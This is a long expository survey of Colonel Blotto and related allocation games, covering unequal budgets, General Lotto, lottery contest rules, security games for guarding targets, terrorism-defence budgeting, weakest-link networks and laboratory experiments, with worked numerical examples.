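The game with unequal budgets and three or more fronts remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson worked out how much each side should send to a front and how often. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, set out the distributions and extend them. If the fronts are equally valuable and A/B is greater than 2/n, the equilibrium is as follows:

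- The stronger side sends each front an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2B/n.
- The weaker side sends a front nothing with probability 1 − A/B, and otherwise draws from the same range.

On average, the weaker side wins a share A/(2B) of the fronts.

Suppose two sides with budgets of 60 and 100 units compete on ten fronts. The stronger side sends each front between 0 and 20 units, or 10 on average. The weaker side leaves each front empty 40% of the time and otherwise also sends between 0 and 20. It wins half the fronts it contests, so it wins three of the ten on average.

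Neither side can do better. A force of x units beats the stronger side's draw on a front with probability x/20, up to a maximum of 1. Each unit the weaker side sends therefore adds at most 1/20 of a front, and its 60 units win at most three fronts on average, however it divides them. The stronger side beats the weaker side's draw on a front with probability 0.4 if it sends a token force, and each further unit up to 20 adds 0.03. Its 100 units therefore win at most 10 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.03, or seven fronts on average. Each side chooses its odds so that the other gains nothing by moving units between fronts.

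The opponent could exploit any fixed allocation. If the stronger side always sent 10 units to each front, the weaker side could win five of the ten fronts by sending 12 units to each of those five. If the weaker side always sent 6 to each front, the stronger side could win all ten by splitting its units evenly.

The amounts sent to different fronts also have to be correlated. If the stronger side drew ten independent numbers between 0 and 20, they would add up to 100 on average, but the total would have a standard deviation of about 18 and exceed the budget half the time. A high draw on one front must therefore come with lower draws elsewhere.

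In this example, both sides can arrange that by pairing fronts. The stronger side groups the ten fronts into five pairs. For each pair, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 20, then sends u units to one front and 20 − u to the other. Each front receives a uniformly distributed amount, and the total is always 100. The weaker side picks six fronts at random, groups them into three pairs and does the same, so it always spends exactly 60. Pairing does not help the opponent, because the average number of fronts won depends only on how often each front receives each amount.

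Both sides have to randomize. The stronger side splits its force across all the fronts in unpredictable proportions. The weaker side abandons four fronts, chosen at random, so that it can concentrate its force and compete on the other six.

### Very weak sides and the General Lotto game

As its budget falls, the weaker side contests fewer fronts at a time but sends as much as before to each of those. In the example, it fights on six fronts with 60 units, four with 40 and two with 20. The pattern requires at least two fronts, so that the second can balance a high or low draw on the first. With fewer than 20 units, the weaker side also cannot send 20 to any front.

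This is why the main result requires A/B to be greater than 2/n. Below that limit, the weaker side contests two randomly chosen fronts on average and sends each a random amount between 0 and its whole budget. With 15 units against 100, it wins an average of about 0.67 fronts out of ten, compared with 0.75 if the formula A/(2B) still applied. The stronger side sends a front exactly 15 units, the most its opponent could send, a third of the time, and a random smaller amount otherwise.

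*Errata* (Roberson, 2010) corrected two points in the original paper. The case where A/B equals 2/n belongs with the lower ratios, and at those ratios the stronger side may have equilibrium distributions other than the one originally given. The corrections did not change the average number of fronts each side wins. If the weaker side has fewer than 10 units, it wins none, since the stronger side can send 10 to every front.

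*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) compares this with the *General Lotto game*, in which each side has to meet its budget only on average. The draws on different fronts can then be independent, and the weaker side wins a share A/(2B) of the fronts however small its budget. The two games have the same payoffs when A/B is at least 2/n and differ below that. With 5 units against 100 in the Lotto game, the weaker side leaves each of the ten fronts empty 95% of the time and otherwise sends it up to 20 units. It wins a quarter of a front on average, but would win nothing in the Blotto game.

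The Lotto game better fits an inspectorate that can save part of its annual budget for a large raid, while the Blotto game better fits a general who has to fight tonight with the troops at hand. Paarporn and Marden report that much recent work starts from the Lotto game because it has exact solutions for all budgets and front values, while the Blotto game has them only in special cases. Lotto results can overstate what a very weak side could achieve in a single engagement.

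### Whole units

Battalions and patrol cars come in whole units, which makes exact solutions harder to find. The mathematician Sergiu Hart made the main advance in 2008 by simplifying the game, as Dziubiński explains. First, each side divides its units into n piles, and chance decides which piles meet. This game has the same value as the Blotto game because a player can always assign piles to fronts at random. Second, each side chooses only how often piles of each size appear, keeping the average size equal to its total units divided by n. This is a whole-number General Lotto game. If a player can divide its units into sets of piles that produce the best frequencies, those sets also solve the Blotto game.

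Hart solved the game for equal budgets and for some nearly equal ones. Dziubiński extended the solution to most games in which the weaker side is not very weak. If there are ten fronts and the stronger side has 100 units, his solution covers a weaker side with 10 units or with 18 to 99, but not one with 11 to 17. At most of these unsolved budgets, the weaker side would like to contest fewer than two fronts at a time.

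A computer can still solve a particular game without a formula. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 units among ten fronts, far too many to compare one by one. But only the probability of sending each amount to each front affects the average result. A program can therefore go through the fronts in order, tracking the probability of having each number of units left. Dziubiński credits Ahmadinejad and colleagues with the first method, in 2019, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and Behnezhad and colleagues with a version that tracks probabilities in this way and is fast enough for practical use.

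### When luck helps decide a front

Under the lottery rule, a side with a units on a front beats an opponent with b units there with probability a/(a + b). As in the six-unit game, neither side needs secrecy. If the fronts are equally valuable, both sides divide their units evenly in equilibrium. Kovenock and Roberson trace this version of the game to a 1958 paper by Lawrence Friedman.

Suppose the stronger side sends B/n to every front. If the weaker side sends a units to a front, its chance of winning there is a/(a + B/n), which rises more slowly as a grows. Returns diminish in the same way on every front, so the weaker side's best reply is to send A/n to each, which equalizes its marginal gains. By the same reasoning, the stronger side's best reply to an even split is also an even split. The weaker side then wins an average share A/(A + B) of the fronts. With 60 units against 100, that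 is 37.5%, compared with 30% under the winner-take-all rule.

Many real contests fall between the two rules. One model gives a side probability aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ) of winning a front. This is the lottery rule when r = 1, and it approaches winner-take-all as r grows. With equal budgets, an even split by both sides remains an equilibrium as long as r is no more than 2. At r = 2, a side with twice as many soldiers on a front wins it 80% of the time. If r is greater than 2 and there are enough fronts, a side facing an even split does better to abandon some of them. With r = 4, for example, a side with 25% more soldiers on a front wins it 71% of the time. By abandoning two of ten fronts, a side can have that advantage on the other eight and win 5.7 fronts on average.

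Whether to announce an even split or concentrate on randomly chosen fronts thus depends on how decisive a small local advantage is. Commanders and security planners may have to estimate this from past engagements, and the estimate may affect their allocation more than refining the equilibrium would.

### Fronts of different value

Both sides send more to fronts that are worth more, though still unpredictably under the winner-take-all rule. Gross and Wagner solved the game for three hills and equal forces by replacing the equal-sided triangle with one whose sides are proportional to the hills' values. If the hills are worth 5, 4 and 3 and each side has 12 units, each side sends them 5, 4 and 3 units on average, and the actual amounts range from zero to 10, 8 and 6. If one hill is worth at least as much as the other two together, no such triangle exists, and both sides should send everything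 to that hill. Neither side then has a reason to change, even if it knows the other's plan, because it would be giving up a hill worth 7, for example, to win two worth 3 and 2.

In equilibrium under the lottery rule, both sides divide their budgets in proportion to the fronts' values. Golany and colleagues, by contrast, found that proportional division was not optimal against either chance or an adversary in their model. Proportional division suits contests with diminishing returns in which the opponent also spreads his effort.

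The two sides may also value the same front differently. A border town may matter more to the people who live there than to the army attacking it. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and Kovenock and Roberson show that it can have several equilibria with different payoffs, even when both sides know all the values and budgets. In the Lotto version, each side acts on every front as though it were bidding in an auction, where each unit it bids gives up the value that unit could have won elsewhere. Which side bids like the stronger one on a given front depends on how much each side values the front and how much value each gives up per unit. Both sides may use up their budgets at more than one pair of these per-unit values, and a side cannot tell from the theory alone which equilibrium its opponent expects.

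A player who does not know how the opponent values the fronts can plan for the worst by treating the game as zero-sum in his own values. The resulting strategy guarantees him a minimum value whatever the opponent wants, but it may leave too many units on fronts the opponent does not care about.

### Winning a majority

So far each side has tried to win as much total value as possible. But a political party may care only about winning most of the districts, and then the correlation between fronts directly affects the result. Suppose one plan always wins three fronts out of ten, and another wins all ten 30% of the time and none otherwise. Both win three fronts on average, but only the second ever wins a majority.

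A weaker side that needs a majority therefore has a reason to seek results that vary together across fronts. It may do well to leave some fronts empty and concentrate on just enough to win. The pairing method is no longer safe for either side because it controls only the average number of fronts won. The defender's problem changes even more in a weakest-link system, where losing one front means losing everything.

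### Keeping some units back

In the Blotto game, an unspent unit is worthless. But soldiers held in barracks and money left in a bank usually keep some of their value, which gives both sides a reason to hold back. Roberson and Kvasov analyse a game in which each front is worth v to either side and an unspent unit is worth 1.

With ten fronts and budgets of 60 and 100, there are three possible outcomes:

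| Value of each front | Weaker side sends | Stronger side sends | Fronts won by weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 of 60 | 50 of 100 | 5 |
| 20 | 60 of 60 | about 77 of 100 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 60 of 60 | 100 of 100 | 3 |

When fronts are worth 10 each, each side on average sends 50 units and wins fronts worth 50, so neither gains from the contest. The stronger side's extra 40 units do not help, because any further unit it sent would win, on average, only what it is worth unspent. When fronts are worth 20, the stronger side keeps about 23 units and lets the weaker side win nearly four fronts. Both sides send all their units once a front is worth more than about 33. A large reserve may therefore reflect a sensible view of what the fronts are worth rather than excessive caution.

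### Not knowing the opponent's budget

The equilibrium strategies require less information than they seem to. In the example with equal fronts, the stronger side draws amounts between 0 and 20, a range it can work out from its own budget of 100 and the number of fronts. Against this strategy, a weaker side with budget A wins at most A/20 fronts on average. If A turns out to be 40 instead of 60, the stronger side loses an average of two fronts instead of three, and it would still have chosen the same plan.

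The weaker side needs to estimate its opponent's budget, because that determines how many fronts to abandon. Suppose it has 60 units and prepares for an opponent with 100, but the opponent has 150. The right plan would have been to contest four fronts at a time with up to 30 units on each, which wins two fronts on average. Instead, the weaker side contests six fronts with up to 20 units on each. It still wins two on average if the opponent follows the usual equilibrium strategy, but only 1.5 if the opponent knows about the mistake and sends 20 units to as many fronts as possible. In this example, underestimating the opponent's budget by a third loses the weaker side at most half a front on average.

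### Resources placed in advance

Some resources, such as fortifications, have to be in place before the contest, and the opponent can see them. If the stronger side in the example places all 100 units openly, it can do no better than to put 10 on each front. It then loses five fronts instead of three, because the weaker side can see exactly how many units it needs to win each one.

The stronger side loses much less if it places only half of its units openly. For example, it could station 5 units openly at each front and divide the other 50 in secret. It can leave a front with only its 5 visible units about 27% of the time and otherwise draw that front's total uniformly between 5 and 18.7, which keeps the average at 10 per front. The weaker side's 60 units then win at most 60/18.7, or about 3.2, fronts on average. In this example, a visible garrison at every front with an unpredictable reserve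 is therefore almost as good as a completely secret allocation.

### An air war in several stages

When a contest has several stages, each side must also divide its resources between winning now and being stronger later. RAND researchers studied this problem in the 1950s as a campaign of repeated air strikes. In *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959), each side divides its aircraft among three missions at every strike. Counter-air missions destroy enemy aircraft, air-defence missions reduce the damage from the enemy's counter-air missions, and ground-support missions help the army. Only ground support counts directly towards the final result.

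The solution is easiest to see by working backwards. On the last strike, neither side gains from destroying enemy aircraft or protecting its own, because no aircraft will fly again. Both sides should therefore send all their aircraft to ground support. Earlier in the campaign, destroying an enemy aircraft prevents every mission it would have flown later. Suppose each counter-air mission destroys a quarter of an aircraft on average, and every surviving aircraft would fly ground support on each remaining strike. Ignoring air defence, a counter-air mission is then worth more than a ground-support mission when more than four strikes remain after the current one.

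Air defence makes the early strikes harder to plan. It is useful only if the enemy attacks, and an attack does most damage where there is no defence, so each side wants to hide its choice. The number of strikes left therefore affects both where a side should concentrate and whether it needs to be unpredictable. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1960) analyses a similar campaign in which bombers could fly counter-air or ground-support missions and fighters could fly air-defence or ground-support missions.

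Working backwards requires both sides to know when the campaign will end. A commander who expects the war to last another month will keep attacking airfields, while one who expects a ceasefire tomorrow will support the army. Two sides with identical forces may therefore concentrate on different missions if they disagree about the end date.

### Smaller games on each front, and more than two players

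After dividing its units among fronts, each side must still decide how to use them. A political party, for example, divides its money among states, and its campaign in each state then decides how to spend it. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of problem. The two sides allocate their units and then play a smaller game on each front, with payoffs determined by how many units each side has there.

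If units are indivisible and each side cares about its total result across the fronts, an equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. If only the result on the worst front matters and both sides allocate units, there may be no equilibrium. Each side can still calculate the best result it can guarantee, but the two guarantees may not match. When they don't, at least one side would want to change its plan after learning the other's. With the same goal, an equilibrium does exist if only the defender has units to allocate, as in many security problems. For divisible units, Afiouni and colleagues consider plans that fix the allocation and randomize only in the smaller games. There is often no equilibrium in such plans.

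Games with more than two players are much harder to solve if the players also value the fronts differently. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method exists for PPAD-hard problems. The result holds even if each player has only three units. Each player then has a manageable number of possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players' choices affect one another.

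If each player has one unit and ties split a front's value equally, a computer can quickly find an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Bichler and Ghosh do not resolve the case of two units. If ties favour some players over others, finding an equilibrium can be hard even with one unit each and identical values. A planner facing several rivals cannot assume that they will reach an equilibrium, since they may be unable to compute one.

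### Opponents who do not play the equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not depend on the opponent's skill. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls that this attracted RAND's military analysts to the theory, since an enemy's mistakes could help but never hurt anyone who played such a strategy. But some mistakes bring no gain. The table shows how many of the ten fronts the weaker side wins on average with 60 units against 100.

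| Weaker side's plan | Against 10 units on every front | Against the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units on every front | 0 | 3 |
| 12 units on each of five fronts | 5 | 3 |
| All 60 units on one front | 1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 3 | 3 |

By playing its equilibrium strategy, the stronger side automatically gains if the opponent masses all 60 units on one front, because 40 of them are wasted. It gains nothing extra if the opponent predictably sends 6 units to every front. The stronger side could win all ten fronts in that case by sending 10 units to each, but it would win only five if the opponent expected this plan.

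Whether the stronger side should take that risk depends on the probability q that the opponent splits evenly. Suppose that otherwise he anticipates the plan and sends 12 units to each of five fronts. Sending 10 everywhere then wins 10q + 5(1 − q) fronts on average. If q is above 40%, this exceeds the seven that the equilibrium strategy guarantees. A commander who has repeatedly seen an opponent split evenly may reasonably take the chance, while one who knows little about the opponent has good reason to use the equilibrium strategy.

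The guarantee also holds only if the model describes the contest correctly. Dalkey reports that RAND's early enthusiasm for game theory faded because realistic military games were too hard to solve and because most of them, apart from tactical battles, were not zero-sum. In a nuclear war, for example, both sides can suffer disastrous losses. He concludes that military planners should treat the results of game theory as hypotheses and test them with more detailed simulations.

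## Theory: defending many targets against an attacker who picks one

In the Colonel Blotto game, the opponent fights on every front at once, but a terrorist or burglar usually strikes in one place and may first spend weeks learning how often guards visit it. Game theorists model this as a *security game*. The defender has too few guards to cover all the fronts, called targets, and chooses the probability of guarding each one. The attacker learns those probabilities and picks a target. A model of this kind produced the patrol schedules at Los Angeles airport.

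### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard has to protect two targets. A successful attack would do 8 units of damage at the first and 4 at the second, and an attack always fails if the guard is there. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

| Guard's schedule | Expected loss if he attacks the first | Expected loss if he attacks the second | Loss the defender should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
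| Always at the first | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time at each | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-thirds at the first, one-third at the second | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

If the guard always stays at the larger target, worth 8, the attacker goes to the smaller one, worth 4, and the loss is 4. Dividing the guard's time equally is no better, because the attacker then goes to the larger target and succeeds half the time, for an expected loss of 4. The best schedule makes the expected losses at the two targets equal. If the guard is at the larger target with probability p, these losses are 8(1 − p) and 4p, which both equal about 2.67 when p = 2/3. With any other p, the attacker could choose a target with a higher expected loss.

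A third target worth 1 would get no protection. The attacker could be sure of destroying it, but he expects to do more damage at either of the others, and guarding it would leave those two more exposed.

The same reasoning works for any number of targets. Let L be the expected loss under the best schedule. A target worth v gets a guard with probability 1 − L/v if v is greater than L, and never gets one otherwise. With m guards and k protected targets, these probabilities add up to m, so

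L = (k − m)/(1/v₁ + … + 1/vₖ).

In the example, a second guard would reduce L to 8/11, or about 0.73, and the third target would then be worth protecting. Each day, the two guards should choose at random which one of the three targets to leave unguarded, with probabilities of 1/11 for the first target, 2/11 for the second and 8/11 for the third.

*Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) notes that daily rosters for M identical guards who can go anywhere can give targets any set of protection probabilities that add up to M or less, as long as none exceeds 1. Air marshals have less freedom because each must fly a tour that returns to its starting point, so some sets of probabilities are impossible.

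The advantage of the best odds over equal odds depends on how unequal the targets are. The best odds reduce the loss by a third in the two-target example, but would not reduce it at all if the targets were identical. In one randomly generated game in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), they reduced the loss by about 80%.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a guard fully protects a target, that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded but not which are guarded that day, and that he gains exactly what the defender loses. If any of these assumptions is false, the best schedule can change.

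A guard who stops only half the attacks they face should stay at the larger target. An attack there destroys 4 on average, the same as an attack on the smaller target, and moving the guard even occasionally would make the larger one more attractive to the attacker. Randomizing helps in this game only if the guard stops more than half the attacks they face.

If the attacker learns where the guard is each day, the random schedule is worse than always guarding the larger target. The attacker hits whichever target is unguarded, which is the smaller one two days in three and the larger one on the third, so the average loss is 5.33 instead of 4.

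The attacker may also know less than the model assumes. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual argument that he knows the odds, which is that the defender has to act every day while the attacker can wait and watch. That argument fails if he watches for only a few days or not at all. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the defender often needn't worry about this. If the attacker can strike only one target, and any patrol could also cover just part of its round, the defender's best schedule against an attacker who knows the odds is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. In their computer experiments, exceptions were very rare even without the condition on patrols, but fairly common when the attacker could strike several targets.

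An attacker may value the targets differently from the defender. If he finds the two targets in the example equally attractive, he will go wherever the guard is less often. The guard should then spend slightly more than half the time at the first target, so that the attacker chooses the second. This lowers the expected loss from 2.67 to about 2. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, find that a state should put more security at the target the terrorist values more, even if the state values the other more.

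### Dividing a budget among sites

Money can be divided to give every site a little protection, whereas a guard is either present at a site or absent. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) studies a defender who divides a budget among sites before an attacker chooses one. In the simplest case the sites are independent, meaning that money spent at one does not protect the others.

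Suppose three sites are worth 16, 8 and 2, and each unit of spending on a site halves the chance that an attack there succeeds. The first unit should go to the largest site, where it reduces the expected loss from an attack to 8. The two larger sites are then equally attractive to the attacker, so the defender has to protect both. With three units, two go to the largest site and one to the next, and an attack on either destroys 4 on average. The smallest site gets nothing until the defender has spent five units on the other two.

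Mathews and Lowenberg describe Powell's method for many sites as a minimax procedure, in which the defender minimizes the most the attacker can achieve. This defender makes the protected sites equally attractive to attack, even if some cost far more to protect than others, whereas a planner facing only chance would spend so that the next unit brought the same gain at each site. The defender also doesn't need to randomize. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* points out that the game always has a very simple equilibrium when the defender allocates first, while many Blotto games have only complicated mixed-strategy equilibria.

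Powell next allows the defender to spend money on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. Their advantage over site protection grows with the number of sites that need protecting. In the example, one more unit spent on site protection halves the attacker's best result if only one site needs protecting. If several sites are tied, the defender has to divide the unit among them, and the reduction is only 29% with two sites, 13% with five and 7% with ten. If a unit spent on intelligence would stop 15% of attacks wherever they were aimed, it would be worse than site protection with up to four tied sites and better with five or more.

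Powell also considers threats that are partly natural. A hospital that can treat victims of a deliberate anthrax release can also treat patients in an ordinary epidemic. In the earlier example, putting all four units at the larger site was best against the storm, and dividing them 3–1 was best against the saboteur. If only one of the two will strike, the 3–1 division is better once the chance that it will be the saboteur exceeds a quarter. A fairly small chance of a deliberate attack can justify spreading protection, because concentration loses more against the saboteur than it gains against the storm.

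In these models, the size of the attack is fixed. Zhuang and Bier (2007) argue that a defender should also predict how much effort the attacker will make, since the attacker can adjust his effort as well as his choice of target. According to Mathews and Lowenberg, the attacker may respond to stronger defences by attacking with more force, and both sides can end up worse off.

### Not knowing what the attacker wants

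*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) also models the last of Powell's settings, in which the defender is unsure which sites the attacker prefers. Bier (2005) had explained the model's policy implications in a report with the same title. A successful attack on site i is worth aᵢ to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of dᵢ. The attacker sees the defences and chooses the site with the highest aᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that an attack there succeeds. The defender knows dᵢ and pᵢ but has only a probability distribution for the attacker's values.

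Uncertainty about the attacker's values leads the defender to hedge. If the defender knew those values, a tiny change in protection could make the attacker switch from one site to another. When they are unknown, a change in protection only makes an attack on each site somewhat more or less likely, and several sites may be worth protecting. Bier observes that nobody would spend a whole security budget on defending against smallpox, however terrible an attack would be, because potential attackers may have no access to the virus.

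The defender should still leave some sites unprotected. Suppose the defender would lose 8 from an attack on a large site and 2 from an attack on a small one, and has no idea which the attacker prefers. If the attacker's values for the two sites are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, he chooses each site with probability equal to its pᵢ divided by the sum of both. Each unit of spending again halves pᵢ. With only one unit, the defender should spend it all on the large site. The attacker then picks the small site two times out of three, and the expected loss is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 4, or 2.67. Dividing the unit equally would raise the expected loss to about 3.5. Although the small site is the more likely target, it is worth protecting only once the budget exceeds about 1.3 units.

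A site can also be too secure. Suppose the large site has its one unit, so attacks there succeed half the time, and someone offers to protect the small site for free.

| Chance that an attack on the small site succeeds | Chance that the attacker picks the large site | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 2.67 |
| 62% | 45% | 2.47 |
| 30% | 63% | 2.73 |
| 10% | 83% | 3.37 |

A little free protection at the small site helps, because that site is often attacked. But beyond some point, making it safer shifts too many attacks to the large site, and the defender is better off with no protection at the small site than with nearly perfect protection there.

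For the same reason, separate owners tend to spend too much on protection. Each benefits from diverting attacks to the others, who must then spend more to divert them back. Bier imagines an expensive technology that protects buildings of more than 100 storeys. If attackers then turn to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings benefit but society gains little. A single defender responsible for all the sites would take the losses at the other sites into account. Owners tend to spend too little when one owner's protection also helps the rest, as antivirus software can, because each has a reason to let others pay.

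### Grants to small states

Bier applied the model to the grants that the US government gave states to prepare for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the mid-2000s the formula guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, so the states shared about 40% of the money equally, regardless of size or risk. Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, put the equal share at more than a third. For every $1 billion in grants, the minimum came to about $15 per person in Wyoming, which had about half a million people, and about 40 cents per person in New York State.

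Some states divided their grants among counties in a similar way. An official in a rural county of Washington State complained that "we're getting stuff we won't use" and said the equipment could have gone to Seattle. Congress also had a programme for the largest and highest-risk cities, but within about a year it grew from seven cities to 80.

In the model, protecting unlikely targets wastes money and can also divert attackers to more valuable ones. The waste was probably the bigger problem in Wyoming. If few terrorists would have attacked the state anyway, protecting it could not have diverted many of them, but the same money might have done much more in New York.

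Some analysts defended the minimum as necessary to win political support for more urgent spending. Bier doubts that it had to be so high, since it was larger than the minimum in most federal grant programmes. A better defence is that the grants also paid for general emergency preparedness. Fire crews and radios are useful in a flood, and Powell's mixed-threat model includes that benefit. The benefit justifies some spending in places that terrorists ignore, but it doesn't justify giving every state the same minimum.

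### Public and secret defences

In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender does at least as well by announcing its defences as by hiding them. It can always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and announcing a different one may steer the attacker towards a less damaging site. In the example with one unit, an attacker who did not know the large site was protected would choose each site half the time, and the expected loss would be 3 instead of 2.67.

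Airlines do not reveal which flights carry air marshals, an apparent exception that arises because marshals are indivisible. Bier notes that if a flight could carry a fraction of a marshal, and the first fraction did the most good, it might be best to put some on every flight and tell everyone. With too few whole marshals to cover every flight, the defender should keep each day's assignments secret but can still publish the probability that a flight has one, as in the security game.

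Secrecy can also help when the attacker is unsure what the targets are worth. Computer security teams set up "honeypots", worthless machines that look valuable, to waste intruders' time. An attacker might treat heavy protection as a sign of value, and some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them brings more prestige. A government that has spent its budget badly has another reason to keep its defenses secret, because attackers could otherwise learn which valuable sites are unprotected.

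The most awkward case is when only the defender knows which sites are weak. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell points out that spending more on a weak site reduces the damage an attack would do but may reveal the weakness. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) describe an equilibrium of his model in which the defender ignores vulnerability when allocating money, so the attacker learns nothing from the allocation. They regard this as a form of secrecy, although the spending is public.

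### When every front must hold

The models so far assume that losing one site does not affect the others, but a weakest-link system fails if any one site falls. A computer network is an example if an intruder can enter it through any of several flaws. Paarporn and Marden solve the General Lotto version of this problem. A defender with budget X, facing an attacker with budget Y on n fronts, does as well as if there were one front and the attacker had a budget of nY. The defender's chance of holding every front is X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

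With X = 100 and Y = 20, the defender's chances fall quickly as the number of fronts grows:

| Fronts | Attacker's equivalent budget on one front | Chance of holding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 200 | 25% |

With five fronts, the defender draws a number between 0 and 40 and sends that many units to each front. The attacker draws a number from the same range and sends that many units to one randomly chosen front. Each side uses its budget on average, and each has an even chance of drawing the higher number.

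The attacker concentrates on one front because he needs only one success. Since every front has the same protection, a smaller attack on a second front could never succeed where the larger one failed. The defender protects all the fronts equally because the attacker is equally likely to choose any of them, and leaving one unprotected would make the protection of the others useless.

With ten fronts, the defender doesn't have enough resources to do this every time. Half the time it sends nothing anywhere, and the rest of the time it sends the same randomly chosen amount to all ten fronts. Leaving a different random half of the fronts bare each time would be much worse, because at least one front would always be bare and the attacker could find it by sending a token force to each.

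These results depend heavily on the attacker being able to exceed his budget sometimes. With two fronts, he does nothing 60% of the time and otherwise attacks with up to 100 units. If he could never send more than 20, the defender could put 50 on each of two fronts, or 20 on each of five, and never lose, as long as ties favour the defender.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, find the same pattern when neither side has a fixed budget but force is costly. In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one target in a weakest-link network, because a second successful attack would gain him nothing. Their model also shows the value of backups. They measure a system's exposure by counting each essential part as 1 and each group of n interchangeable parts as 1/n, so adding a backup for each of three essential parts cuts the exposure from 3 to 1.5.

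Under the lottery rule, the attacker spreads his force instead. Kovenock and Roberson report a solution by Derek Clark and Kai Konrad in which both sides divide their forces equally among all the fronts and neither randomizes. Extra force on any one front brings diminishing returns, so the attacker does better with several small attacks than with one large one. If the defender values the system nine times as much as the attacker values breaking it, the defender sends nine times as much force to each front and has a 90% chance of holding it. The chance of holding every front is 59% with five fronts and 35% with ten.

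Real systems often face several kinds of attack, each requiring different defences. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) extends the model to this case and gives upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance of success. The upper bound comes from strategies in which the attacker again puts all his effort into one kind of attack, chosen at random.

### Too many targets to guard

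The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (2010) that guarding particular targets rarely achieves much, even when they do not depend on one another. He points out that the United States has about five million commercial buildings, that the chance of an attack on any one of them is almost zero, and that terrorists who find one target protected can easily choose another. Officials had listed about 200 important bridges for protection, but the country also has about 590,000 highway overpasses. He would compare every protective measure with doing nothing and using the money saved to rebuild and compensate any victims.

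The security game supports much of this argument. With m guards and n identical targets worth v, the best schedule limits the expected loss to v(1 − m/n). Spreading 200 guards over 590,000 overpasses would therefore reduce the expected loss by only about 0.03%. Perfectly protecting the 200 most valuable bridges would still leave the attacker free to destroy the 201st.

Bier reaches a similar conclusion about large numbers of similar sites. Suppose an attack is certain to hit one site and cause a $100 million loss, and a visible barrier costing $1 million halves the loss at its site. If there are fewer than 50 identical sites, the defender should put a barrier at each one. If there are more, it should build none, because barriers at every site would cost more than the $50 million they save, and barriers at only some would send the attacker to a site without one.

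But some targets are more worth protecting than others. Bier gives the example of a country with one large water system in its capital and hundreds of small ones in towns. An attacker may be as willing to hit a small system as the large one, but he is very unlikely to choose any particular small one, so only the large system may be worth protecting. Mueller himself makes exceptions for nuclear plants, major ports, a few national symbols and possibly airliners, since attacks on airliners can keep people from flying for years.

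Mueller also claims that terrorists choose targets almost at random, often because they are nearby, which would make it pointless to predict their preferences. Mathews and Lowenberg disagree, citing evidence that terrorists respond to incentives and change targets when security improves. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) use experts' rankings of targets to estimate what attackers want, which requires less information than a full set of probabilities.

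The evidence that terrorists change targets weakens Mueller's claim about randomness but supports his point about displacement. If attackers switch targets, protection can be worthwhile only if the new targets are less valuable or harder to attack. In Israel, some suicide bombers who found shopping malls well guarded blew themselves up in the street instead. Israeli officials said this saved lives, but Mueller replies that people are often more crowded on the pavement than inside a mall.

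Measures that do not depend on guessing the target avoid this problem. Mueller's criticism covers guards, barriers and screening, but not policing or intelligence. Powell's model includes these general measures, and Bier recommends making attacks more costly when there are too many sites to protect. If an attack costs the attacker K, he attacks only if aᵢpᵢ is greater than K for some site. When K is low, raising it can make site protection more useful, because a little more security may then deter him entirely. When K is already high, attacks are so unlikely that site protection is hardly worth buying, which is why close allies spend little on defending against each other.

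## Laboratory experiments and tournaments

Mathematicians took decades to solve the Colonel Blotto game, so ordinary people are unlikely to play it well at first sight. Experimenters have tested this by giving volunteers tokens to divide among boxes on a screen. In some experiments people play the same game many times, which shows whether they learn. In tournaments each entrant submits a single allocation, which is matched against everyone else's.

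### Whether weaker players abandon fronts

In equilibrium under the winner-take-all rule, a weaker side leaves some randomly chosen fronts empty so that it can match its opponent on the rest. Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, reached the same strategy by considering how people judge performance. The stronger of two competitors would always win if judges examined everything they did, but when judges examine only a small sample, the weaker can sometimes win by giving up on some occasions and matching the rival on others.

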